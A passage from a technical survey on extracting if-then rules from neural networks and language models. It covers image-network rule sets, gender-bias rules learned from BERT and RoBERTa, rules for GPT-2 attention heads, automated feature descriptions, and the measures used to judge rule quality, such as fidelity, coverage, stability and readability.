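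The harder test was on image networks. The table shows averages over ten trials with VGG, a 16-layer network that Bologna and colleagues adapted to each task:

| Task | Training images | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 60,000 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| happy or unhappy faces | 28,709 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
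| cracks in buildings | 32,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

On digits, the rules make about seven times as many mistakes as the network. On faces, always answering "unhappy" would be right 75% of the time. The fidelity figures may also be too high, because when rules for different classes fire on the same image, FidexGlo runs the network and keeps only the rules that agree with it. The rules therefore can't replace the network on such images.

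Each condition is about the brightness of one pixel. Some rules for cracks are easy to interpret because they require a dark spot near the centre and a bright background. One of these covers 4,549 training images. A rule for happy faces, with conditions on pixels around the mouth and teeth, covers only 27. Nobody is likely to read thousands of rules, but a user can look up the ones that apply to a particular image.

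### Costs and differences between runs

The three methods differ in what they treat as a candidate, which largely determines the cost of each test:

| | Anchors | NeuroRule (2026) | Fidex and FidexGlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | a rule for one input | a complete rule set | a rule for one input, extended by one threshold |
| One evaluation | new runs of the network, often hundreds | applying all the rules to every available input | checking which training records the rule covers |
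| Size of a search | up to ten rules kept per round | 100 rule sets for 200 generations | up to 20 steps for each training record |
| Source of randomness | the variations | the initial population, crossover and mutation | skipped inputs and thresholds |

Anchors needs new outputs from the network throughout its search, while NeuroRule and FidexGlo can run the network once on each input and store the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that Anchors took from a few seconds to a few minutes to produce an explanation. A NeuroRule run evaluates about 20,000 rule sets. The computation FidexGlo needs grows with the square of the number of training records, because it builds a rule for each record and tests it on all the others. Bologna and colleagues give an example that took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

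That was possible only because Fidex skipped most of the thresholds. The crack images have 4,096 pixels with 255 thresholds each, more than a million in total. At each step, Fidex ignored a random 95% of the pixels and 95% of the thresholds for the remaining pixels, leaving about 2,600 to try. On a data set with 34 inputs, skipping up to 70–80% made little difference to the results. When Fidex skipped 99% for a random forest, fidelity stayed high, but the rules covered only 41% of the test records.

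Without skipping, and with the inputs in a fixed order, Fidex always returns the same rule for the same network and input. With skipping, the totals remain stable. For digits, the number of rules had a standard deviation of only 34 over the ten trials, although each trial used a separately trained network. Kodavanti and colleagues likewise found that accuracy varied less between runs when they added the second objective. Neither paper examines whether different runs produce the same rules, and runs with similar totals can give very different explanations. Amoukou and Brunel compared the rules themselves, but only for Anchors and their own method on random forests.

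## Can candidate rules be generated for language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next or fill a gap. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 64 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers, but a reader would learn very little from a box rule over those numbers, because a single number rarely stands for a property of the text and almost no point in the box corresponds to a real token.

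Researchers therefore describe less than the whole model. Some describe only how it responds to one narrow question with a few possible answers. Others describe one small part of it, such as an attention head or hidden unit.

### One narrow question

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) studied the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and are small by current standards. They predict a missing word anywhere in a sentence, and the study tested whether they would put "He" or "She" before text such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer".

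The encoding has 26 true-or-false variables: five periods of birth, nine parts of the world, ten occupations and two genders. At most one variable in each group can be true. If none is, the sentence uses a phrase such as "an unknown place". The model accepts a record if it gives the pronoun matching the record's gender a higher probability than the other pronoun. For a nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, one model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, but a narrower lead would have produced the same result.

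Blum and colleagues then ran a version of Angluin's Horn-rule learner that uses random records in place of equivalence queries. The original learner may never stop if the model doesn't follow Horn rules. For example, a model might accept a female dancer in Europe and a male dancer in Africa but reject their overlap, a record that contains only "dancer" and no gender. The original learner can then keep adding and deleting a rule against that record. When a rejected record is the overlap of accepted ones, the new version excludes it with a special rule that applies to that record alone. The other rules it learns are the Horn rules that the model does follow.

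The table shows the rules about occupation and gender alone that appeared in all ten runs with up to 200 equivalence queries:

| Occupation | Pronoun ruled out | Models |
|---|---|---|
| priest, mathematician, footballer, banker | she | all four |
| nurse | he | all four |
| diplomat | she | all except RoBERTa-large |
| lawyer | she | all except BERT-large |
| dancer | he | both large models |
| singer | he | BERT-large |
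| fashion designer | he | RoBERTa-large |

The two exceptions for "she" have their own rules. For BERT-large, the rule is "if lawyer and female, then Australia", which means the model writes "She" for a lawyer only if the sentence mentions Australia.

Blum and colleagues chose the ten occupations after measuring the models' preferences directly, so these rules confirm a known bias more than they reveal a new one. The rules also describe the answers to only one form of sentence, and earlier research had found that changing only the tense can change such results.

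The search was also hardly necessary, because the template produces only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, counting the "unknown" phrases. Each run with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, tested the same four models again, with eight occupations and no "unknown" phrases. They grew decision trees from the models' answers and calculated how many sentences they needed to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a fidelity of at least 80%. They needed between 124 and 546, depending on tree size and the number of errors allowed. But the template has only 360 sentences, so the smallest sample is about a third of the full set and the largest exceeds it. Collecting the answers took between one and a half and nine minutes. Querying every sentence would have taken about as long and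 given the exact fidelity. Occupation was again the most important feature in the trees, and the most frequent rule was "if nurse, then female".

Query learning has also worked on transformers, the type of network used in current language models, when the task has exact rules. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages and extracted finite automata from them. The method found the correct automaton whenever the transformer had learned the language, but it tolerates little noise in the answers to its queries.

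*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) presents a method that learns if-then rules separating a model's successes on a task from its failures. The method then switches off groups of hidden units to find those that influence the model's decision. For each influential unit, it learns another rule that predicts when intervening on the unit will reverse the decision.

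### Rules for attention heads

An attention head moves information between positions in a text. At each position, it divides its attention among all the tokens so far and combines information from them in proportion to their shares. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules for the heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

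They describe what goes into and out of a head with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a list of activations as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features, and some correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "if". The task is to explain when an output feature is active in terms of the input features. There are three types of rule:

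- A skip-gram rule requires one token now and another earlier. One feature is active at "then" if "If" came before it.
- An absence rule adds an exception. Another feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. A third feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

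Candidate skip-gram rules come from the head's weights. For an earlier feature k and a current feature q, two scores are important:

value(k) = u · V d(k)

attention(q, k) = Q d(q) · K d(k)

Here d(k) and d(q) are the patterns of the two input features, u is the pattern that detects the output feature, and V, Q and K are the head's weight matrices. The first score measures how much k activates the output feature when the head attends to k. The second measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k. If both are positive, "k earlier, q now" is a candidate rule.

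The dictionary has 24,576 input features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small set of texts. The description joins the top-ranked pairs with "or". The first ranking method needs only weights, as did Alexander and Mozer's method of fitting templates to single units.

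The web-address feature shows how an exception arises. "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079, while "twitter" has −0.007 and 0.097. Suppose every input feature has an activation of 10, and ignore all other tokens. Without "twitter", "://" gets all the attention and contributes 1.19 to the output feature. With "twitter", the two tokens split the attention in the ratio e⁷·⁹ to e⁹·⁷, so "://" gets only 14% and the total contribution falls to 0.11. "Twitter" suppresses the feature mostly by reducing the attention on "://", since its own negative contribution is small.

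Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 features per head. Each feature's test set contained 50 of the texts that activated it most and 50 random texts that did not activate it. About 100 pairs described most features well. Ranking by sensitivity found more of the activating texts with fewer pairs, but with lower precision, meaning a larger share of its predicted activations were wrong. The comparison slightly favors short descriptions, because a description that never predicts an activation is assigned a precision of 100%.

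The rules worked less well in higher layers, where descriptions also needed more pairs. Each rule uses only one feature at each of two positions, but attention can depend on many, including features for a token's position. The method also has no exact way to carry rules through the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

Exceptions appear to be common. In the first layer, more than a quarter of features have a possible distractor like "twitter" according to the paper's abstract, or more than a third according to its introduction. The share rises in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distractor. When Friedman and colleagues inserted copies of a distractor at the start of texts, each copy lowered the feature's activation further.

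Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use a language model to generate candidate rules. Given a summary of a head's attention patterns, the model writes Python programs intended to reproduce them from the text alone. The method then ranks the programs by how well they predict the head's attention on new texts. Fewer than 1,000 programs were enough to imitate the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, with a median overlap of up to 70% between predicted and actual attention on simple stories.

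A program can also replace the head in the model. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. TinyLlama and Llama-3B are larger than BERT, but all three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Most descriptions of this kind are sentences, not programs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces the approach to Bills and colleagues. In 2023, they had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's hidden units from the texts that activated them most, then use the descriptions to predict the units' activations. A description such as "references to food safety" gives the candidate rule "if the text refers to food safety, the unit is active."

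The two common tests of a description are simulation and detection. In simulation, a language model reads only the description and predicts how active the unit is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model only decides whether a passage activates the unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system based on detection and open models reduced the cost about 150-fold. Testing descriptions can still cost more than proposing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports costs of about $5 for describing 540 features of the small model Llama 3.2 1B and $45 for scoring the descriptions.

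Researchers now usually describe features from sparse autoencoders rather than single hidden units, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 random features with 100 random hidden units of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Descriptions predicted new activations significantly better for the features.

### Why strong examples give broad descriptions

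*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a standard set-up in which the describing model sees the ten sentences that activate a feature most, and the test uses ten random sentences that don't activate it. The strong examples show what activates the feature, but not which similar sentences fail to activate it. For example, the correct description of Friedman's feature excludes web addresses with "twitter", but ten ordinary web addresses fit "the end of a web address" equally well, so they give the describing model no evidence for the exception.

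Random sentences rarely expose the mistake. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a Twitter address, ten random sentences have only a 1% chance of including one. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test has this weakness.

The remedy is to test on near-misses, which are inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 activating passages, 10 passages with no activation, and 10 near-misses. If the near-misses for the web-address feature were all Twitter addresses, the broad description would be right on every activating passage but only half of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 75%, compared with 100% without the near-misses.

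For near-misses, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses passages in which the feature being tested is inactive but a similar one is active. It shows the describing model weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

In *DECODE* (2026), experts reviewed descriptions of features, and one case shows why comparing similar features is useful. One feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a similar feature was active only on "state". Each description had seemed faithful, and an expert noticed only by comparing the two features that the first seemed to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state". The experts gave little weight to the automatic scores.

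The proportion of matching tokens in a test also affects how accurate a rule appears. Suppose a feature responds to 500 of 50,000 tokens, and a description covers all 500 but also 5% of the rest. About 95% of the tokens it selects are correct in a test with equal numbers of both kinds, but only 17% are correct over the whole vocabulary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that fixed group sizes favour broad rules, and scores its rules about letters on the whole test vocabulary instead. It also gives the describing model 30 tokens from outside the set, matched to those inside in length and frequency, as examples of what to exclude.

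Another way to find counterexamples is to write new text that fits the description and run the model on it. *FADE* (2025) found descriptions so broad that text written from them did not reliably activate the features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with description scores above 0.9 that never responded to such text. For three of them, the generated passages may be at fault, because they began with the words meant to activate the feature. Some other features responded reliably but had low description scores, even though their descriptions appeared sensible, so the usual score can be too high or too low.

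If a feature is never active in the available texts, the describing model has no examples to work from. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) instead uses the tokens that a feature makes more or less likely in the model's output. For each feature that had seemed dead, it built 1,600 prompts from these tokens and from descriptions based on them. In 423 cases, a start marker and a single token were enough to activate the feature. This proves that the feature can be active, but one success in up to 1,600 attempts is weak evidence that the description is right.

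## How is the quality of an extracted rule set judged?

In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed judging extracted rules by their accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Researchers still use these four criteria, usually with coverage as a fifth, but a rule set can do well on one and badly on another. Scores also depend heavily on the test inputs, both for ordinary rule sets and for sentences that describe hidden units.

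### The measures

Let h(x) be the true label of an input x, N(x) the network's answer and R(x) the rules' answer. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, defines two of the criteria over a test set:

accuracy = share of test inputs with R(x) = h(x)

fidelity = share of test inputs with R(x) = N(x)

Consistency compares the rules with a set R′ from another training session. Zhou calls the rules consistent if both sets classify the test inputs in the same way. As a share, this becomes

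consistency = share of test inputs with R(x) = R′(x)

Comprehensibility has no formula of its own. Researchers usually report the number of rules and the average number of antecedents per rule. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add coverage, which they call completeness:

coverage = share of inputs that satisfy the "if" part of at least one rule

The meaning of a fidelity figure depends on coverage. If the rules cover 80% of the inputs and agree with the network on 95% of those, their fidelity is 95% over the covered inputs but only 76% over all inputs, counting a missing answer as a disagreement. A paper that reports fidelity only over the covered inputs makes rules with low coverage look better than they are.

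"Consistency" can also mean that the rules in a single set do not contradict each other. This is independent of consistency across runs. A program could extract the same two contradictory rules every time, and two runs could produce very different rule sets that are each free of contradictions. In the rest of this section, "stability" means consistency across runs, and "freedom from contradiction" means consistency within a set.

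### How far accuracy can differ from the network's

Fidelity limits how much more or less accurate than the network the rules can be. Wherever the rules and the network give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. Only the inputs on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ, and those are a share 1 − fidelity of the total. Therefore

|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

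Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying a network, on heart-disease data. The network's accuracy was 84.5%, and the tree's fidelity was 94.1%, meaning that it agreed with the network on 94.1% of examples. The tree's accuracy therefore had to be within 5.9 points of the network's, between 78.6% and 90.4%, and they measured it at 81.8%.

With two classes, the three figures determine even more, because exactly one side is right whenever the tree and the network disagree. The disagreements add up to 5.9%, and the network is ahead by 2.7 points, so the network is right in 4.3% of cases where the tree is wrong, and the tree is right in 1.6% where the network is wrong. The other two entries follow:

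| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 80.2% | 4.3% |
| Network wrong | 1.6% | 13.9% |

A rule set can be as accurate as the network and still have low fidelity, because the two can make their mistakes on different inputs. If each is right 70% of the time and they are never wrong on the same input, they agree on only 40% of inputs. In general, fidelity is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus 100%, and at most 100% minus the difference between the accuracies.

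*xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts logic programs from networks, infers that the rules have high fidelity because their accuracy is close to the network's. For one network, the accuracies were 96.3% for the network and 94% for the rules, so fidelity must be between 90.3% and 97.7%. The inference is roughly right here, but only because both accuracies are high. On the diabetes data that Kodavanti and colleagues used, the network was right on 72.6% of ordinary records and the evolved rules on 71.2%. These accuracies are closer together, but fidelity could be anywhere from 43.8% to 98.6%.

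### When high fidelity means little

Suppose a network that screens for a rare disease outputs "no" for 95% of inputs. The rule "always no" then has a fidelity of 95%, although it gives no information about when the network outputs "yes".

The remedy is to measure fidelity separately for each of the network's answers. The table compares this rule with a rule set that, out of 100 inputs, finds four of the network's five "yes" answers and wrongly predicts "yes" for two others:

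| | "Always no" | Other rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 95% | 97% |
| Share of the network's "yes" answers that the rules reproduce | 0% | 80% |
| Share of the network's "no" answers that the rules reproduce | 100% | 98% |
| Average of the two shares | 50% | 89% |
| Share of the rules' "yes" answers that the network shares | none given | 67% |

Ordinary fidelity differs by only two points, but fidelity averaged over the two classes differs by 39. The last row is also worth reporting because a third of this rule set's "yes" predictions disagree with the network's output.

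Some measures cannot give a constant rule a good score at all. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) extracts true-or-false rules from a model that ranks news articles, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau-b. For every pair of articles, this measure checks whether the model and the rules put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

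Here P is the number of pairs, C counts the pairs that the model and the rules put in the same order, and D counts those they put in opposite orders. T₁ counts the pairs that the model leaves tied, and T₂ counts those that the rules leave tied. A rule that gives every article the same answer ties all the pairs, so the denominator is zero and there is no score. This happened in the paper at extraction thresholds above 0.8, because the rules became contradictions such as "a and not a" or truisms such as "a or not a".

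### Which inputs count

Coverage and fidelity can be measured as shares of the records in a data set or of the volume of the input space, and the two shares can differ greatly. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of 50 inputs fills 0.9⁵⁰ of the volume, or about 0.5%. But it can contain most of the records, because real data tend to cluster and a few extreme values often stretch the range. If 99.9% of the records fall within the box's interval for each input, at most 50 × 0.1% = 5% of them lie outside the box.

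Rules that match the network everywhere in this box and nowhere else would therefore have a fidelity of at least 95% on the data and about 0.5% on uniformly random inputs. The first figure shows how well the rules describe the network's treatment of ordinary patients, while the second better indicates how well they describe its response to faulty sensors or deliberately strange inputs.

Agreement with the network can also be measured on any subset of the data. Measuring it on the cases that the network gets wrong shows whether the rules reproduce the network's mistakes. According to the heart disease table, TREPAN's tree agrees with the network on about 95% of the cases that the network gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. The gap was much wider for NN2Rules' shortened list of nursery rules, which matched only about half of the network's errors.

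The choice is harder still for a network that controls something, because its outputs affect which inputs it receives next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes fidelity in the situations that arise when the network is in control from fidelity in those that arise when the rules are. If the rules have a 99% chance of choosing the same action as the network at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they agree on all of the first 100 steps is only 37%. After the first disagreement, the network and the rules may each face situations that the other never meets.

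Agreement on single decisions is a poor guide to how well rules would perform in the network's place. Bewley describes an experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Another group used a decision tree to imitate a network that played a Mario game. As the tree grew, its average reward levelled off at about 30% below the network's.

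### Averages and guarantees

Fidelity is an average, so it doesn't show where the network and the extracted rules disagree. At 99.9% fidelity, they disagree on about 1,000 of every million decisions, and all 1,000 could concern one small group of people. A verified rule matches the network on every input in its region, but it gives no information about inputs outside that region.

Verification and sampling can be combined to assess fidelity. Thrun's 10,000 verified rules for the robot arm covered 84.4% of the joint settings by volume, so the fidelity of the whole rule set across all settings is at least 84.4%, whatever default rule handles the rest. Testing the default rule on a sample of the uncovered settings would show how much it adds.

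*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* uses a similarity measure called λ to bound the error of any approximate formula, and says that researchers assessed the errors of earlier methods "informally". This is unfair to the earlier work, because fidelity on held-out test data is a formal measurement with a known sampling error, though it does not give a bound for every input.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

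Zhou came to doubt the four criteria because of a program he had developed with two colleagues. One setting of the program produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, the other produced rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and the criteria did not determine which was better.

He argues that when the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the true label lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. Several researchers had found extracted rules that were more accurate than the network they came from, and making such rules more faithful would tend to make them less accurate.

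Zhou concludes that rule extraction has two purposes, and that each calls for only three of the four criteria:

- To replace the network with something accurate and readable, drop fidelity. The network is then only a tool for finding good rules.
- To understand how the network works, drop accuracy. Rules that outperform the network are then undesirable, since they do not describe what it actually does.

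He considers replacement the main purpose, reasoning that people choose neural networks because they are more accurate on some problems, and so want that accuracy in a readable form. This reasoning applies less well to a network that a hospital or bank already uses and intends to keep. Bewley treats both purposes as equally worthwhile but agrees that there is no sensible halfway point between them. He calls it an actively bad result when rules meant to explain a network generalise better than the network does, because this can hide the network's limitations. By this standard, Kodavanti and colleagues' rules, which outperformed their network on patients with extreme values, are better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it.

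Stan and colleagues instead recommend that papers report both accuracy and faithfulness, their term for fidelity. The heart-disease figures show why this can be useful even to someone with only one purpose. The network is right and the tree is wrong in 4.3% of cases, and correcting the tree on these cases would raise its fidelity to 98.4% and its accuracy to 86.1%. The conflict that Zhou describes arises only in the 15.5% of cases that the network gets wrong. Readers can separate these two groups only if a paper reports both measures.

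This reply does not refute Zhou's argument, because reporting both measures is different from trying to maximise both. Once the tree has corrected the 4.3%, any further gain in one measure lowers the other, so the designer has to decide which to favour based on what the rules are for. Raising either measure to 100% would lower the other to 84.5%.

### Contradictions and gaps

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* examines rule sets without reference to any particular network. A set is consistent, in the sense of freedom from contradiction, if some network could obey all its rules. It is exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for every input. Wurm shows with rules for a network with one numerical input that neither property implies the other:

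| Rules | Free of contradiction | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| if x ≤ 0, the output is 0; if x ≥ 0, the output is 0 | yes | yes |
| if x ≤ 0, the output is 0 | yes | no |
| if x ≤ 0, the output is 0; if x ≥ −1, the output is 1 | no | yes |
| if x ≤ 0, the output is 0; if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the output is 1 | no | no |

The rules in the last row give two different outputs at x = 0 and none at x = 2. Being free of contradiction and exhaustive does not guarantee fidelity. The rules in the first row have both properties, but they are wrong on every input for a network that always outputs 1.

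Rules can also contradict each other even if they never apply to the same input. For example, no ReLU network can satisfy both "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x > 0, the output is 1", because its output is continuous. Wurm proves that a ReLU network can satisfy all the rules if there is a gap between the regions of any two rules and every rule allows at least one output.

Checking either property is co-NP-hard for box, oblique and M-of-N rules. Checking for contradictions is hard because rules can combine conditions with "or". If all the rules are conjunctive box rules that predict a class, a program can compare them in pairs. Two rules conflict if they predict different classes and their intervals overlap for every input. A set of 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

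Finding gaps, or inputs that no rule covers, is hard even for conjunctive rules. Each clause of a 3SAT formula can be turned into a rule that covers the cases in which the clause is false. For example, the clause "p or q or not r" becomes the rule "if not p and not q and r". An input that none of these rules covers makes every clause true, so a fast method for finding gaps would also solve 3SAT quickly.

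Monotonicity rules only compare the outputs for two inputs. They are easy to check but never exhaustive, because a network that gives the same output for every input satisfies all of them, whatever that output is.

### Why rules cannot fix a numerical output

Wurm proves that if a finite set of box, oblique and M-of-N rules is free of contradiction and determines the output of a ReLU network for every input, then the network's function is constant.

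For example, suppose a network's output equals its input x between 0 and 1. Ten rules can describe the output there to within 0.1, including "if x is between 0.3 and 0.4, then the output is between 0.3 and 0.4". A second network could first increase each x between 0.3 and 0.4 by half its distance to the nearer end of that interval, then compute the output as before. At 0.35, the output would be 0.375 instead of 0.35. Nothing changes at 0.3 and 0.4, so the function still has no jumps, and a ReLU network can compute it. The second network satisfies all ten rules but computes a different function from the first. The same construction works with 1,000 rules, in a narrower interval.

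The general proof follows the same steps. A ReLU network that is not constant has a small box of inputs in which its output changes linearly. The box can be chosen small enough that each rule's "if" part holds either everywhere in it or nowhere. Shifting the inputs inside the box while keeping its edges fixed changes some outputs, but every new output is one the original network gives elsewhere in the box, where the same rules apply. The new network therefore satisfies all the rules too, so the rules do not determine the output.

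This is because the "if" part of such a rule refers only to the input and the "then" part only to the output, so no rule of this form can express that the output equals x.

Rules can still achieve 100% fidelity on class labels. Suppose the network in the example answers "yes" when its output is at least 0.5. The rules "if x ≥ 0.5, then yes" and "if x < 0.5, then no" give the network's label for every input between 0 and 1. They also match the second network, which has different outputs but the same labels. NN2Rules, which reads rules from a ReLU network's linear regions, likewise reproduces every class label without specifying the numerical outputs behind them. Its inputs are also categorical, with finitely many combinations, whereas Wurm's theorem concerns real-valued inputs.

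### Overlaps, order and default rules

Two rules that predict different classes can apply to the same input, so one has to override the other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls this negative overlap and connects it with the difficulty of computing correct explanations. If "unpaid debts" leads to "reject" and "high income" leads to "accept", the overriding rule alone does not fully explain the decision to an applicant with both. A full explanation also includes why that rule overrode the other, which a person cannot work out when there are many weighted rules.

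An ordered list avoids conflicts by using the first rule that applies, so each rule also depends on none of the earlier rules applying. In the list "if A, then yes; else if B and C, then no; else if D, then yes", the third rule applies only when D is true, A is false, and B and C are not both true, but a count of its antecedents includes only D.

People seem to find unordered rules easier to use than ordered ones. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a study in which students made predictions with several kinds of rule model and were least accurate with the only one that linked its rules by "else-if". The paper suggests that the ordering may be the reason, although the models also differed in other ways. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted unordered rules faster and more accurately than ordered lists.

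A default rule assigns a class to every input that the other class rules don't cover, but it doesn't explain those answers. If the default supplies 90% of the answers, a fidelity of 95% may mostly reflect how often the network gives its most common answer. It therefore helps to report the coverage and fidelity of the other rules separately.

Coverage can also show how many rules a person needs to read. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) presents AXSGC, a method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The table gives the share of papers that the ten broadest rules cover, in comparison with another method, LogicXGNN:

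| Citation data | AXSGC | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.8% | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | 85.5% | 20.4% |
| PubMed | 98.8% | 53.4% |

Ten AXSGC rules for PubMed cover almost every paper. Two rule sets of the same length can differ greatly in how much ten of their rules cover, so the total number of rules does not measure this.

### Do people understand shorter rule sets better?

Craven and Shavlik counted splits and conditions because comprehensibility is, in their words, "problematic to measure". The two kinds of count can rank rule lists differently. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) print two rule lists that both pick out the same 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. One list has 11 rules and 13 conditions, and most of its rules test a single feature such as a foul smell. The other has only seven rules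 but 35 conditions.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule set slow readers down. They wrote rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. The main effects on the time for a correct answer were:

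| Change to the rule set | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| one more line | about 1 second longer |
| one more term in each conclusion | about 2 seconds longer |
| one more intermediate concept | about 6 seconds longer |
| defining concepts by name instead of writing them out in the rules | 8 to 13 seconds longer |
| repeating the same conditions in more lines | no significant effect |

Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which one. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 participants.

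The result for named concepts matters for decompositional methods such as Towell and Shavlik's, whose rules keep the hidden units as named intermediate conclusions. This makes the rule set shorter, but a reader has to look up each name. Substituting the hidden-unit rules into the final ones could make the rules quicker to use, even though they would be longer. This may not hold for names that readers already know. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes saved time. They also cite a study that found a preference for simple splits over oblique ones.

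Earlier experiments had supported the usual assumption that shorter models are easier to understand. In a 2011 study by Huysmans and others, which Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise, people using larger models took longer, made more mistakes and felt less confident. Piltaver and others found a clear relationship between the size of decision trees and how hard they were to use.

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied which of two rules people find more plausible. They paired short and long rules of similar generality on traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms, and collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people over five experiments. Participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and on two of the four topics they slightly preferred longer ones. A rule that lists several signs of a poisonous mushroom may seem better supported than one that lists a single sign, even if both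 are equally reliable. However, plausibility is a doubtful measure of an extracted rule's quality, because a plausible rule can be wrong about the network.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the form of an explanation and its audience also matter. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answers with and without seeing an explanation. People who had learned from rules did much better when they could see the rules, whereas lists of feature weights were easier to remember. The complexity of the explanations had no significant effect.

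*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a financial model, including a mathematical formula, rules that award points, and what it calls a directional rule. With each of the four, 92–100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People in finance and risk management preferred the directional rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers preferred the point-based rules in 72%.

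Rule and condition counts are a reasonable guide to reading time for rule sets in the same format. They are a poor way to compare different formats, and they do not indicate whether readers will remember or believe a rule. Stan and colleagues describe studies with human subjects as scarce.

### Stability across runs

Low stability can come from the extraction method or from the networks. Suppose two training runs produce networks that agree on 96% of inputs, and each rule set has 95% fidelity to its own network. The rule sets can disagree only on inputs where the networks disagree or where a rule set disagrees with its own network, so they agree on at least 100 − 4 − 5 − 5 = 86% of inputs. Even with perfect fidelity, they would agree on only 96%, and their disagreement on the other 4% would correctly reflect a difference between the networks. To test the extraction method alone, researchers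 need to run it several times on the same network.

Two rule sets can also contain different rules but classify every input identically. For example, "if A, then yes; if B and C, then yes" is equivalent to "if A, then yes; if not A and B and C, then yes." A person who receives the first set and later the second could reasonably think that the network has changed.

*xDNN(ASP)* compares the rules more directly, by how often each input appears in them across five divisions of the data. This shows whether the rules use the same inputs each time, but not whether they use them the same way. For example, "if age is above 60, then accept" and "if age is above 60, then reject" would count as a perfect match.

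### Comparing figures from different papers

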